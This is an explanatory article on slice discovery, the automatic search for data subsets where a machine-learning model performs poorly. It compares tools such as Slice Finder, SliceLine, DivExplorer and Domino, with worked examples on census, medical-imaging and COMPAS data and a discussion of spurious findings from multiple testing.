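# Automatic suggestion of data subsets for analysing machine-learning models, and the risk of spurious findings

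## Choosing data subsets by hand and by machine

A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share a property. Somebody may have recorded the property, such as a patient being over 65, or a computer may extract it, for example by grouping similar photographs. Analysts have long chosen slices by hand, starting from a suspicion about where a model might fail. Slice discovery instead automatically searches for slices on which a trained machine-learning model behaves unusually, most often by making more errors than it does elsewhere. A program goes through many subsets and lists the few that look worst, and the analyst then decides which findings to believe. That decision is hard because a search through enough subsets will usually turn up some that look bad by chance alone.

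### What an average hides

Training a model means adjusting a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. To measure how well the trained model works, developers run it on labelled evaluation data, which are other examples whose right answers they already know, and count its correct and incorrect predictions. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 80%, and its error rate, the share of wrong predictions, is 20%.

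The error rate counts all wrong answers equally, whether the model was nearly undecided or very confident. A loss function makes finer distinctions by also using the probability that the model assigned to each answer. For yes/no questions, the usual choice is log loss. If the model gives probability *p* to the correct answer, the loss on that example is −ln *p*, and the loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. A model that always gives the correct answer probability 1 has a log loss of zero, while one that outputs 50% every time has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.693.

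Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, described a slice discovery tool called Slice Finder and opened with a model trained on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its overall log loss was 0.35, which might pass as acceptable. Broken down by group, the same predictions look like this:

| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
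|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For people with doctorates, the model's loss is closer to that of coin-flipping than to its own average. This hardly affects the overall loss because they make up little more than 1% of the data. Reducing their loss to 0.35 would lower the overall figure by less than 0.003. The last column gives the effect size, which is the difference between the loss on a slice and the loss on the rest of the data, measured in standard deviations. Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size because men are compared with women, whose loss is 0.22, while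 professionals are compared with everyone outside their group, whose loss averages about 0.33.

A gap between groups can also arise by chance from which examples are in the evaluation data. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, a survey of the field by Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), gives a toy example of sixteen loan applicants, nine men and seven women. The model makes three mistakes, all on men. The error rate is 33% for men and zero for women, so the slice of men has a lift (error rate inside the slice minus error rate outside it) of 33 percentage points.

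Statisticians would test this against a null hypothesis of no real difference, which here means that the model errs as often for women as for men. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Three mistakes can fall on sixteen people in 560 ways, and in 84 of those all three people are men, so the p-value is 84/560, or 0.15. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so this 33-point lift on sixteen people is not significant. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so 0.15 is not the probability that it is true. The calculation also assumes that somebody decided to compare men with women before looking at where the errors fell.

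### Slicing by hand: ActiVis

Analysts can compare slices by a neural network's activations as well as by its errors. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, and for each input every neuron outputs a number, its activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers that represents the input. The list is called an embedding when similar inputs get similar lists, so that they can be treated as lying close together. A network may be equally accurate on two groups of inputs and still produce quite different activations for them.

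Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built *ACTIVIS*, a tool for making such comparisons. They designed it with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, which deployed it on its internal machine-learning platform. The central display is a grid with one column for each neuron and one row for each subset, where a darker dot marks a stronger average activation. Each class (a category the model can output) has a row by default. Users can add other subsets defined by a phrase in the text, the model's output, or a condition on a recorded feature, such as age over 20 or topic equal to sports.

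In an imagined example, a user called Susan has trained a network to sort questions into six types by what they ask for, such as a number, a description or a place. Among the number questions that the model got wrong, she sees many that it labelled as requests for a description. These often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She makes a subset of all questions that begin that way and adds it to the grid, where its row shows no visible pattern. She takes this as a sign that the model has not learned to tell the different purposes of such questions apart, and trains other models. ActiVis does not test this interpretation, and a row that averages over several types of question might look blurred even if the model handled every type well.

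Averaging the activations takes little computation. It means multiplying a table of subset membership by a table of activations, and Kahng and colleagues put the time at roughly that of running the model on its test data. Thinking of a subset to examine is harder. They gave low priority to making new subsets available in real time, because users often already had one in mind. But subsets can be defined in endless ways, and one of the engineers commented that the tool could suggest interesting ones itself. For text, these might be phrases whose activations are very similar to those of a given class or example, or very different from them. Susan would then not have had to notice "What is" herself, because the program would have compared many phrases with the number questions and listed the most and least similar. Such a list is based only on activations, so a phrase could appear on it even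 if the model made no errors on the questions containing it.

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, raised a more basic objection to ActiVis and to two similar tools, MLCube and Google's GridViz. The user picks the subsets and may miss those on which the model behaves differently, since these may not match human intuition. Britton's method looks for groups in which a feature affects the predictions in an unusual way. In a model of bicycle hire, for instance, warm weather might raise the predicted number of riders much more at weekends than on weekdays. The objection applies most to an analyst who chooses subsets by sex and age just because the data has those columns. It applies less to Susan, who got her subset from the model's errors, though she still had to read the right errors and see what they had in common.

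### What each way of working finds and misses

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes by eye and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives the condition threatens. Four in five of the pneumothorax images had a drain, which kept the overall AUC up.

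No column in the dataset recorded drains, and nobody had thought to add one. Instead of reading through a model's errors, researchers can list the important subclasses in advance and label the test data for all of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures and found that a model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. With this method, a professional body can agree on definitions before anyone tests a model, but it protects only against failures that someone foresaw when writing the list. Reading through errors can reveal unforeseen failures, though the reader may miss a rare group altogether.

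Slicing by hand is often narrow. In *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), one interviewed expert recalled a project on disparities in medical records with thousands of diagnosis codes. The team searched the literature and kept the codes already known to show disparities, which is a defensible way to choose but a poor way to find new disparities. In a later study with 13 data scientists, nine had analysed subgroups before, none with a dedicated tool, and five mentioned writing the filters themselves with general programming libraries.

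The same 13 participants then used Divisi, which proposes subgroups automatically, on a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. Four expected flight delays to explain the dissatisfaction, but the top subgroups on the list had more to do with Wi-Fi, gate location and online boarding. One participant was surprised and defined a subgroup with long departure delays by hand to check whether the tool had missed it. Dissatisfaction there was lower than in the proposed subgroups. The sessions lasted an hour and had no comparison group, so they show that such a list can correct an analyst's expectations, but not how often it does.

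A program that combines recorded attributes can find only the subsets those attributes describe. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), slicing by such attributes is still the standard approach in medical imaging, and it misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that are not in clinical logs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information available to developers. Other programs group examples by their embeddings instead. These could in principle find a chest drain that nobody had labelled, but they will miss the irregularity that caused a failure if the embedding has suppressed it, which may happen.

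Machines can search for subsets much faster than people can. Sivaraman and colleagues ran Divisi in roughly six seconds on about 75,000 records, each containing a prompt to a language model and two responses, with 5,000 word-group features describing the prompts. People's time goes into labelling and reading. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work with a program that picks out errors that probably belong together and asks a person to confirm only some of them. On several slices of a toxic-comment detection task, this method reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels for slice membership.

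Someone then has to understand the result. An analyst who makes a slice by hand starts from a description, and a rule such as "married, no capital gains" is nearly as clear. For a cluster of photographs, a person has to supply the description. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people a total of 40 slices from two clustering tools and asked them to describe where an object-detection model was failing. People often described the same slice differently. Coherence, the degree to which a slice's members share one description a person can understand, was a weak guide to whether a description identified a real failure. The number of images that fitted a participant's description had no significant association with whether the model did worse on that kind of image. A carmaker that reads a slice as "stop signs in snow" might therefore send its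 test fleet north to investigate a problem the model does not have.

An automatic ranking leaves out knowledge of the domain unless somebody adds it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. That gap of 0.15 is wider than the 0.10 gap for pneumothorax without a drain, so a ranking by gap would put it first. But the team judged it unlikely to matter clinically, since degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. In a milder case, Divisi kept returning slices defined by "neutral" survey ratings, which several users found hard to act on and wanted to exclude.

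Hand-picked slices can also be unreliable. *VibE* (2025) interviewed machine-learning engineers and found that they form a plausible hypothesis about the cause of the errors but seldom validate it, often going straight on to change the model or the data. However, analysts who work by hand usually try fewer subsets, so they have fewer opportunities to mistake a random pattern for a real one.

### Counting the candidates

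How many subsets would a thorough analyst have to look at? Take a table with 20 attributes, each with 5 possible values, and consider slices that fix the value of one, two or three attributes. The number of slices with *k* conditions is the number of ways to choose *k* attributes out of 20, times 5 to the power *k*:

- one condition: 20 × 5 = 100
- two conditions: 190 × 25 = 4,750
- three conditions: 1,140 × 125 = 142,500

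That makes 147,350 slices. At one minute each, they would take about 2,450 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and the model may have changed long before the work is finished. Real tables are often wider. Sivaraman and colleagues report that 100 features with only two values each produce over 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions.

Limiting each subset to one condition would make the job manageable but would miss failures that appear only when conditions are combined. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *FairVis* with a made-up classifier whose accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by a single feature, but as low as 40% for groups defined by two. FairVis partly met the engineer's request, and Kahng and Chau, who had worked on ActiVis, also worked on it. Users can define the groups they already worry about, and the program suggests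 others, ranked by how badly the model performs on them.

Adding conditions also makes each slice smaller. If the census table's 30,000 people were spread evenly over the 125 combinations of three such attributes, each slice would hold 240 people. A fourth condition adds about three million candidate slices, which would hold 48 people each. Because adding conditions produces more subsets with less evidence about each, most tools set a minimum size.

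### The parts of an automatic tool

Every such tool needs a set of descriptors from which to form candidate slices. A descriptor is a yes/no property, such as "the question is long", that defines a slice alone or in combination with others. For a table, the descriptors come from the columns. For images, somebody has to create them first, by annotating the objects in each picture or by clustering. Godfrey and colleagues listed large language models as an open problem in 2025, partly because it was unclear what the attributes should be when a model's task is to generate text.

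The next step is to choose a measure of interest. Error rate and loss are the common choices, but any number that can be computed for a subset will work, including the distance between two sets of average activations that the Facebook engineer had in mind. The choice determines what the tool can find, since a ranking by error would miss a subset with ordinary errors but unusual activations.

The search determines which candidate slices the program evaluates. The program can try every candidate for a small table, but for larger tables it has to narrow the search. Slice Finder starts with slices defined by one condition and adds conditions only where it has not already found a problem. Divisi samples some examples and considers only slices that contain at least one of them.

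The display makes the scores readable, but it can mislead even when every number is correct. In the toy loan table, Godfrey and colleagues list every slice with at least four applicants, worst first. Six slices fall below the overall accuracy of 81%, including men, men aged 30 to 50, men of European ethnicity and everyone aged 30 to 50. All six low scores come from the same three mistakes, though a reader might take them for six separate problems. Partly for this reason, Divisi draws a map of how its slices overlap, which participants used to discard near-duplicates.

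The remaining part is to check whether a proposed slice would look as bad in data not used to find it. Chung and colleagues use statistical tests, with the null hypothesis that the loss inside the slice is no higher than in the rest of the data. Divisi instead keeps some data out of the search, as a holdout, and uses it to compute the figures it displays. Without a check, even a striking result is only a candidate. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports a slice that one search tool, SliceLine, found for a language model answering questions about long documents. The error rate was 93% on questions that shared much of their wording with the document, where the document was not especially long or dense with names. The paper treats this slice and the others it lists as illustrations, not confirmed findings.

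## Searching combinations of recorded attributes for high error

A slice is the set of rows in a table that meet one or more conditions joined by "and", such as "country = DE and age 20 to 30". A program can easily generate thousands of slices. Ranking them is harder, because the highest error rates usually occur in slices of only a few rows, where a high rate can easily be due to chance.

Slice Finder, the tool that Chung and colleagues tried on the census records, looks for large slices defined by few conditions. A condition such as "age = 37" would cover few people, so before searching, the program divides each numerical attribute into ranges, or bins, for instance with the same number of rows in each. If a text attribute has many values, the program keeps the most frequent ones and groups the rest as "other values".

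### Two tests for each slice

Slice Finder first computes each slice's effect size:

effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the losses are equally spread out in both groups, the formula reduces to the difference in mean loss divided by the standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The user sets the threshold with a slider, and Chung and colleagues used 0.4 in several of their experiments. None of the census groups in the earlier table would reach 0.4, though people with doctorates come closest, at 0.33.

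Slices that pass go on to Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different averages without assuming that they are equally large or equally variable:

*t* = (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside / rows inside + variance outside / rows outside)

The significance test depends on the number of rows in the slice. In a table of 30,000 rows where the losses vary equally inside and outside the slice, an effect size of 0.4 gives a *t* of 2 for a slice of 25 rows, which is borderline, and 19 for a slice of 2,500. A slice of 10,000 rows reaches a *t* of 2.4 with an effect size of only 0.03, so a large slice can be statistically significant even when the difference is too small to be worth investigating. Slice Finder therefore tests both effect size and significance, and adjusts the significance test for the number of slices it tries.

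### Searching level by level

The possible slices form a lattice, with the whole dataset at the top, slices with one condition on the level below, slices with two conditions below that, and so on. Slice Finder takes one level at a time:

1. It computes the effect size of every slice on the level.
2. It lines up the slices that reach the threshold, largest first, and tests each one for significance.
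3. It reports those that pass.
4. It adds one more condition to each of the others to form the next level, leaving out any slice that lies within one it has already reported.

The search ends when the program has found as many slices as the user asked for, or when no candidates are left.

Suppose "country = DE" passes both tests, while "age 20 to 30" and "sex = female" fail. The next level then includes women aged 20 to 30 but not Germans aged 20 to 30, because the program has already reported all Germans. This keeps the list short and favours groups large enough to affect the model's overall quality. But if nearly all the German errors fall on people in their twenties, the user will not learn this from the list. The program also searches single conditions before pairs, so a one-condition slice with an effect size of 0.4 comes before a two-condition slice with one of 1.2. On the census data,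 the program did not look at pairs of conditions until the user asked for at least 70 slices.

In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis built a dataset on which the rule against further splitting gives misleading results. It has 50,000 rows and ten attributes, *a* to *j*, each set to 0 or 1 at random. They made the model wrong on half of the rows where *a*, *b* and *c* are all equal. A slice with one condition, such as *a* = 0, should have an error rate of about 12.5%, the same as the whole dataset. Adding *b* = 0 raises the rate to about 25%, and adding *c* = 0 raises it to 50%. Slice Finder reported the six slices in which two of these three attributes have the same fixed value. It then stopped, because the two three-condition slices that caused the errors lay inside slices it had already reported. It found those two when Pastor and colleagues raised the effect-size threshold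 to 1.65, but a user who did not already know the answer would have had no reason to choose that value.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which sorts rows through a series of yes/no questions. They trained it to separate the rows that the model got wrong from those it got right, and treated its branches as slices. Training sets the cut points for numbers automatically, and on the census data the tree was faster than the lattice search when the user wanted fewer than five slices. But each row goes down only one branch, so if two problematic slices overlap, the tree can return at most one of them. Once it has split on marriage, for example, every later slice falls entirely within the married group or entirely outside it. On a set of 984 credit-card transactions, the tree found no more than seven slices before its branches became too small to split. It would also have trouble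 with the artificial dataset, where no single question about *a*, *b* or *c* separates errors from correct answers.

### Planted errors and real ones

Nobody knows every problematic slice in a real dataset, so Chung and colleagues planted some. They made a simple dataset with two attributes on which the model was always right, picked slices at random, and flipped each correct label inside them with a probability of 50%. They then measured how closely the rows in the reported slices matched the rows in the planted ones. The lattice search did best, followed by the decision tree. Clustering, which groups similar rows without using the errors, did much worse. The order was similar when they planted slices in the census data, but both of Slice Finder's methods scored lower. This was partly because the methods also reported problems already in the data, which the scoring counted as mistakes.

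The comparison favours the lattice search because the planted slices were the kind of conjunction it looks for. But clustering also did badly on the real errors, where the average effect size of its clusters was around zero. Grouping similar people did not by itself separate out the people for whom the model performs badly.

These are the first five slices that each of Slice Finder's methods returned for the income model:

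| Method | Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Lattice | Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Lattice | Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Lattice | Capital gain = 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Lattice | Capital gain = 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Tree | Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Tree | Not married, capital gain from 7,298 to under 8,614, less education | 7 | 0.58 |
| Tree | Not married, lower capital gain, more education, 28 or older, over 44 hours a week | 855 | 0.43 |
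| Tree | Not married, lower capital gain, more education, under 28, capital loss over 2,231 | 5 | 1.07 |
| Tree | Not married, lower capital gain, most education, 28 or older, shorter hours | 101 | 0.47 |

The first line is useful because almost half the people in the data are married and the model does clearly worse on them. The evidence for the slices of seven and five people is weaker. Chung and colleagues did not apply the t-test to these slices because, for simplicity, they treated every slice in this part of their evaluation as statistically significant. If losses vary as much inside the slices as outside, *t* would be about 1.5 for the seven people and 2.4 for the five, compared with about 50 for the married people. The slice of seven would fail a single test at the usual 5% level and the slice of five would barely pass, before any correction for the number of slices tried.

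### Trading error against size

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that Slice Finder's preference for short descriptions might hide the most interesting slices. Their program ranks slices by a single score, whatever their number of conditions:

score = *w* × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − *w*) × (total rows / slice rows − 1)

The first part of the score is higher for slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The user chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1. The whole dataset always scores zero, and the program lists only slices that score above zero.

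Suppose a table has 10,000 rows, the average error rate is 10%, and *w* is 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments. Two candidate slices then compare as follows:

| | 500 rows | 50 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 25% | 60% |
| Reward for error | 0.95 × (2.5 − 1) = 1.425 | 0.95 × (6 − 1) = 4.75 |
| Penalty for size | 0.05 × (20 − 1) = 0.95 | 0.05 × (200 − 1) = 9.95 |
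| Score | 0.475 | −5.2 |

Only the larger slice is listed. The smaller slice would score −1.4 even if the model made an error on all 50 of its rows. It is also below the program's default minimum size, which is 1% of the rows or 32 rows, whichever is more. Slice Finder would give a different result, because with plain errors as the loss, the slices' effect sizes are about 0.43 and 1.24, and both have a *t* above 7.

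Even with a weight of 0.95 on error, the size penalty grows quickly as slices shrink. A slice with 5% of the rows needs more than twice the average error rate to score above zero, and one with 1% needs more than 6.2 times the average. If the model is wrong on more than about 16% of all rows, no slice that small can appear in the results.

Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two parts of the score as balanced at a weight of 0.5, where a slice with twice the error rate and half the size of another should get the same score. Under their formula, it gets double the score. The score at this weight is also never positive, because a slice cannot contain more errors than the whole dataset, so a user who wants any results has to set the weight above 0.5.

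The score also lets SliceLine skip most of the lattice without missing a high-scoring slice. Adding a condition can only remove rows, so neither the size of a slice nor its total number of errors can grow. The error rate may rise or fall, but the two totals limit the score that a longer slice could reach. In the same table of 10,000 rows, suppose that "age 20 to 30" covers 2,000 rows with 60 errors, and "country = DE" covers 1,500 rows with 300 errors. Their combination can contain at most 60 errors and must have at least 100 rows to be eligible. In the best case it has exactly 100 rows and 60 errors, which gives a score of −0.2. SliceLine therefore drops the combination, and everything that adds further conditions to it, without checking any rows. Once its list of slices is full, it also drops any candidate whose best possible score is no higher than the lowest on the list.

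With these bounds, Sagadeeva and Boehm searched a census table of 32,561 people in at most 68 seconds under every setting they tried. Their advertising data had 192 million rows and 75.6 million possible single conditions, but only 209 of those conditions covered enough rows, and the program searched six levels in under 45 minutes. They stopped after three or four levels on datasets with many correlated columns, where long combinations still cover many rows and the program can skip little. Sivaraman and colleagues note that lattice searches generally scale poorly to hundreds or thousands of attributes. The advertising example suggests that the number of conditions that meet the minimum size matters more than the width of the table.

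### Keeping every slice above a minimum size

DivExplorer, a tool by Pastor and colleagues, instead computes the error rate of every slice above a minimum size and lets the user sort the results. It uses frequent itemset mining, a family of methods for finding items that often occur together, such as products in shopping baskets. These methods can discard rare combinations early, because a combination can be frequent only if all its parts are. DivExplorer counts the model's errors while it counts the rows, and it took less than 20 seconds on five of the six datasets they tested, even with a minimum size of 1%. On their artificial dataset, it ranked the two triples first.

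DivExplorer measures a slice by its divergence, the rate of a given type of error in the slice minus the rate in the whole dataset. Pastor and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a system that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. COMPAS rated 8.8% of all defendants who did not reoffend within two years as high-risk. Among those who were African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the figure was 30.8%, a divergence of 22 percentage points.

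DivExplorer measures how much each of that slice's four conditions contributes to the divergence using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the divergence. Suppose condition A alone gives a divergence of 4 points, B alone gives 2, and both together give 10. A contributes 4 if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, so its share is 6. By the same reasoning, B's share is 4. For the COMPAS slice, the number of prior offences had the largest share, followed by race, while sex contributed little. These shares describe where the false alarms are concentrated, but they do not establish that COMPAS used race, which may be correlated with other things that affect the score.

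Adding a condition can also lower the divergence. It was 6.2 points for African-American men as a whole, but 0.9 for those with no prior offences. A search that stops at the first bad slice would miss this difference, which helps narrow down where the problem lies.

*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) handles data too large for one machine by spreading the calculations over many computers. It can use measures such as AUC that are not simple averages over rows. To estimate the uncertainty of each result, it recomputes the measure on 20 random resamples of the data. Like Slice Finder, it does not split a slice it has found significant. It splits the others starting with the lowest p-values, on the assumption that a nearly significant slice is more likely to contain a significant one.

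On electricity data, this strategy found 302 significant slices after computing 15,114 candidates, while trying all 30,000 found 317. On a census sample of 3,918 people, it found 374 after computing 30,308 candidates, while trying all 63,861 found only 303. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in the resampling. If so, whether a slice counts as significant depends in many cases on which resamples happen to be drawn. They describe no correction for the number of tests, and by default they allowed slices of a single row.

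### Where attribute searches go wrong

The data contains 14,065 married people and 13,869 husbands and wives, so the first three lines of Slice Finder's list very likely describe married people and then the husbands and wives among them. The rule against further splitting does not prevent this overlap, because "relationship = husband" does not add a condition to "marital status = married", and the program compares the descriptions of groups, not the people they cover.

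DivExplorer can remove some of the repetition by dropping a slice if leaving out one of its conditions hardly changes the divergence. With a tolerance of 5 points, this cut a list of 4,534 census slices to 40, and the top entry changed from white married professionals with no capital gains to married professionals. But the second entry on the shortened list was professionals who were husbands, which overlaps with the first. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) calls such overlap a common issue and subtracts from each slice's score the best score of any more general version of it. Like DivExplorer's rule, this compares a slice only with shorter versions of itself. SliceLine has no such rule, and in the language-model audit in *Measurement Under Selection* it returned both a slice defined by two conditions and a slice defined by the same two plus a third.

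Removing the overlap completely would require comparing the rows themselves. Some methods do this to make a list more varied. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) instead does it to search for a different description of nearly the same rows, which can help an analyst choose between "married" and "husband or wife" as an explanation. Overlap also affects Shapley values. If two conditions always occur together, each gets half the credit it would get alone, so both may look unimportant.

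A minimum size excludes slices of five or seven people, but it excludes others too. SliceLine's default of 1% would exclude both capital-gain slices from the census list, and DivExplorer's setting of 5% in its census analysis would exclude the 400 people with doctorates. A minimum of ten rows is too small to ensure statistical significance, although the documentation for an older version of the Python library SliceLine described its default of 10 as doing so. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, about one in fourteen random sets of ten rows will have an error rate of 30% or more.

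The choice of bins also affects which errors the search finds. A model might be wrong half the time for people aged 28 to 32 and 10% of the time for everyone else. With equal numbers of people at every age, bins of 20 to 29 and 30 to 39 would show error rates of 18% and 22%, which might both fall below the threshold. Finer bins would help here. Pastor and colleagues prove that when a bin is split, at least one of the pieces diverges at least as much as the whole. This also holds when the divergence is only noise, so finer bins make the worst slice in a random pattern look at least as bad as before. They also leave fewer rows in each slice, so more slices fall below the minimum size.

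Incomplete records can hide a failure, as can unrecorded attributes such as the chest drains. Pastor and colleagues removed rows with missing values before their analysis, which is common practice. But if a hospital's records are incomplete mainly for emergency patients, the search will include few of those patients. For data without attributes, *HiBug2* (2025) generates attributes and tags, then searches their combinations, so its slices can be no more accurate than the tags.

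## Clustering learned representations to find groups of errors

Photographs, recordings and free text usually come without a table of attributes to search. An older approach finds groups of errors first and names them afterwards, whereas *HiBug2* starts by generating tags. A program converts each example into an embedding, often reduces its number of dimensions, and looks for groups of similar examples that the model gets wrong. It ranks these groups, and a person or another model then works out what the examples in each one have in common.

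Reading the examples with the highest loss would be simpler than clustering. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examines these examples for a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Nearly all were labelling mistakes, such as a review that called a CD a waste of money but was labelled as having four or five stars. A list like this exposes bad labels, but it doesn't show which kinds of review the model handles badly.

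### Three design choices

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compare six methods by the numbers that represent each image, the way the program shortens them, and the kind of group it can find:

| Method | Representation of each image | Shortened to | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Output of a network that compresses images | – | Linear model |
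| GEORGE | The tested model's own activations | 1 or 2 numbers, or not at all (UMAP) | Gaussian |
| Spotlight | The tested model's own activations | – | Gaussian |
| Barlow | Activations of a second model, trained to withstand small changes to images | – | Decision tree |
| Domino | CLIP embedding | 128 numbers (PCA) | Gaussian |
| PlaneSpot | The tested model's own activations | 2 numbers (scvis) | Gaussian |

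A Gaussian group is a rounded cloud with a centre and a width. Among the methods for shortening representations, PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while UMAP and scvis are designed to keep neighbours together. The table omits how each method uses the model's errors, which matters at least as much. GEORGE can use them indirectly, by grouping the examples of a class according to how far their activations lie from the boundary where the model's prediction changes. Spotlight searches directly for regions of high loss, and Domino lets the user choose how much weight to give errors.

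### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses an embedding that covers both pictures and words. The embedding comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with accompanying text to give a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" similar lists of numbers. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so for these the team trained similar networks on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. Domino needs only the tested model's predictions, not its activations.

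The next step is to fit a mixture model, which treats the data as if it came from several sources. Each source is a slice with its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. The program adjusts the slices to make this score as high as possible:

score = Σᵢ ln Σⱼ P(slice *j*) × P(embedding *i* | slice *j*) × P(label *i* | slice *j*)^γ × P(prediction *i* | slice *j*)^γ

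Here *i* runs over the examples and *j* over the slices. The first factor is the slice's share of the data. The second is highest at the slice's centre and falls off along a bell curve, with a separate width for each number in the embedding. The last two factors are the shares of the slice that have the example's label and the example's prediction. The exponent γ (gamma) sets the weight given to errors. At zero, only the embeddings count. Higher values favour slices whose members all share the same label and the same prediction, such as cars that the model failed to recognise. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10.

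To maximise the score, the program alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and using these probabilities to recalculate the slices' centres, widths and shares. At the start, each slice consists almost entirely of examples with one combination of label and prediction. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from groups of similar embeddings instead, the final slices mixed errors with correct answers.

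The mixture model covers the whole dataset, so some slices contain mostly correct predictions. Domino fits 25 slices and returns those whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of labels. If a slice contains only cars and the model recognises 40% of them, the two mixes differ by 60 percentage points for both "car" and "not car". But suppose half of a slice is missed cars and the other half is false alarms. The model is wrong every time, yet the labels and the predictions are both half "car" and half "not car", so the slice ranks last. A high γ makes such a slice unlikely because it separates the two kinds of error.

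To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, the best description of a slice of cars might be just "car". Domino then takes the dot product of the result with the embedding of each phrase on a long list, and uses the phrase with the highest score as the description. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, Domino chose from 159,830 physicians' reports.

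In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, two slices suggested that a standard image classifier had trouble with car interiors and with racing cars. However, Domino describes a slice by ranking phrases from a list, so some phrase always ranks first, even when the members of the slice have nothing in common. It also cannot return a phrase that is missing from the list.

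### How much weight to give errors

Suppose Domino has to divide 100 photographs of cars into two slices. Fifty show interiors, of which the model misses 30, and fifty show racing cars, of which it misses 20. To keep the arithmetic short, let the embedding be a single number that averages −2 for interiors and 2 for racing cars, with a standard deviation of 1 within each subject. The program could split the photographs by subject or by outcome:

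| | By subject | By outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Slices | 50 interiors, 50 racing cars | 50 missed, 50 recognised |
| Error rates | 60% and 40% | 100% and 0% |
| Share of each slice with the same subject | 100% | 60% |
| Average score per photograph, γ = 1 | −2.79 | −2.90 |
| Average score per photograph, γ = 10 | −8.84 | −2.90 |

Splitting by outcome carries a penalty of about 0.79 per photograph, because a slice with two subjects needs a much wider bell curve. Splitting by subject carries a penalty of 0.67 times γ, because the predictions within each slice vary. The penalties are equal when γ is about 1.17. Above that value, the program chooses a slice that contains only errors but mixes interiors with racing cars, so a person looking through it would struggle to say what it shows.

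Real embeddings contain more numbers, and each one that separates the two subjects adds to the penalty for mixing them. With ten such numbers, the crossover would be at a γ of about 11.7, so a γ of 10 would still split the data by subject. The same γ can therefore favour coherence with one embedding and purity of error with another.

The model fails on every example in the slice of missed cars, but on only 60% of all interiors and 40% of all racing cars. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does not do badly on all the examples that fit the slice's description.

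### Clusters, spotlights and maps

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that clusters the activations of the tested model. A good argument for using these activations is that the final ones determine the model's prediction. If two kinds of benign skin lesion had the same distribution of activations, the model would do equally well on both, so if it does worse on one, the distributions must differ to some degree.

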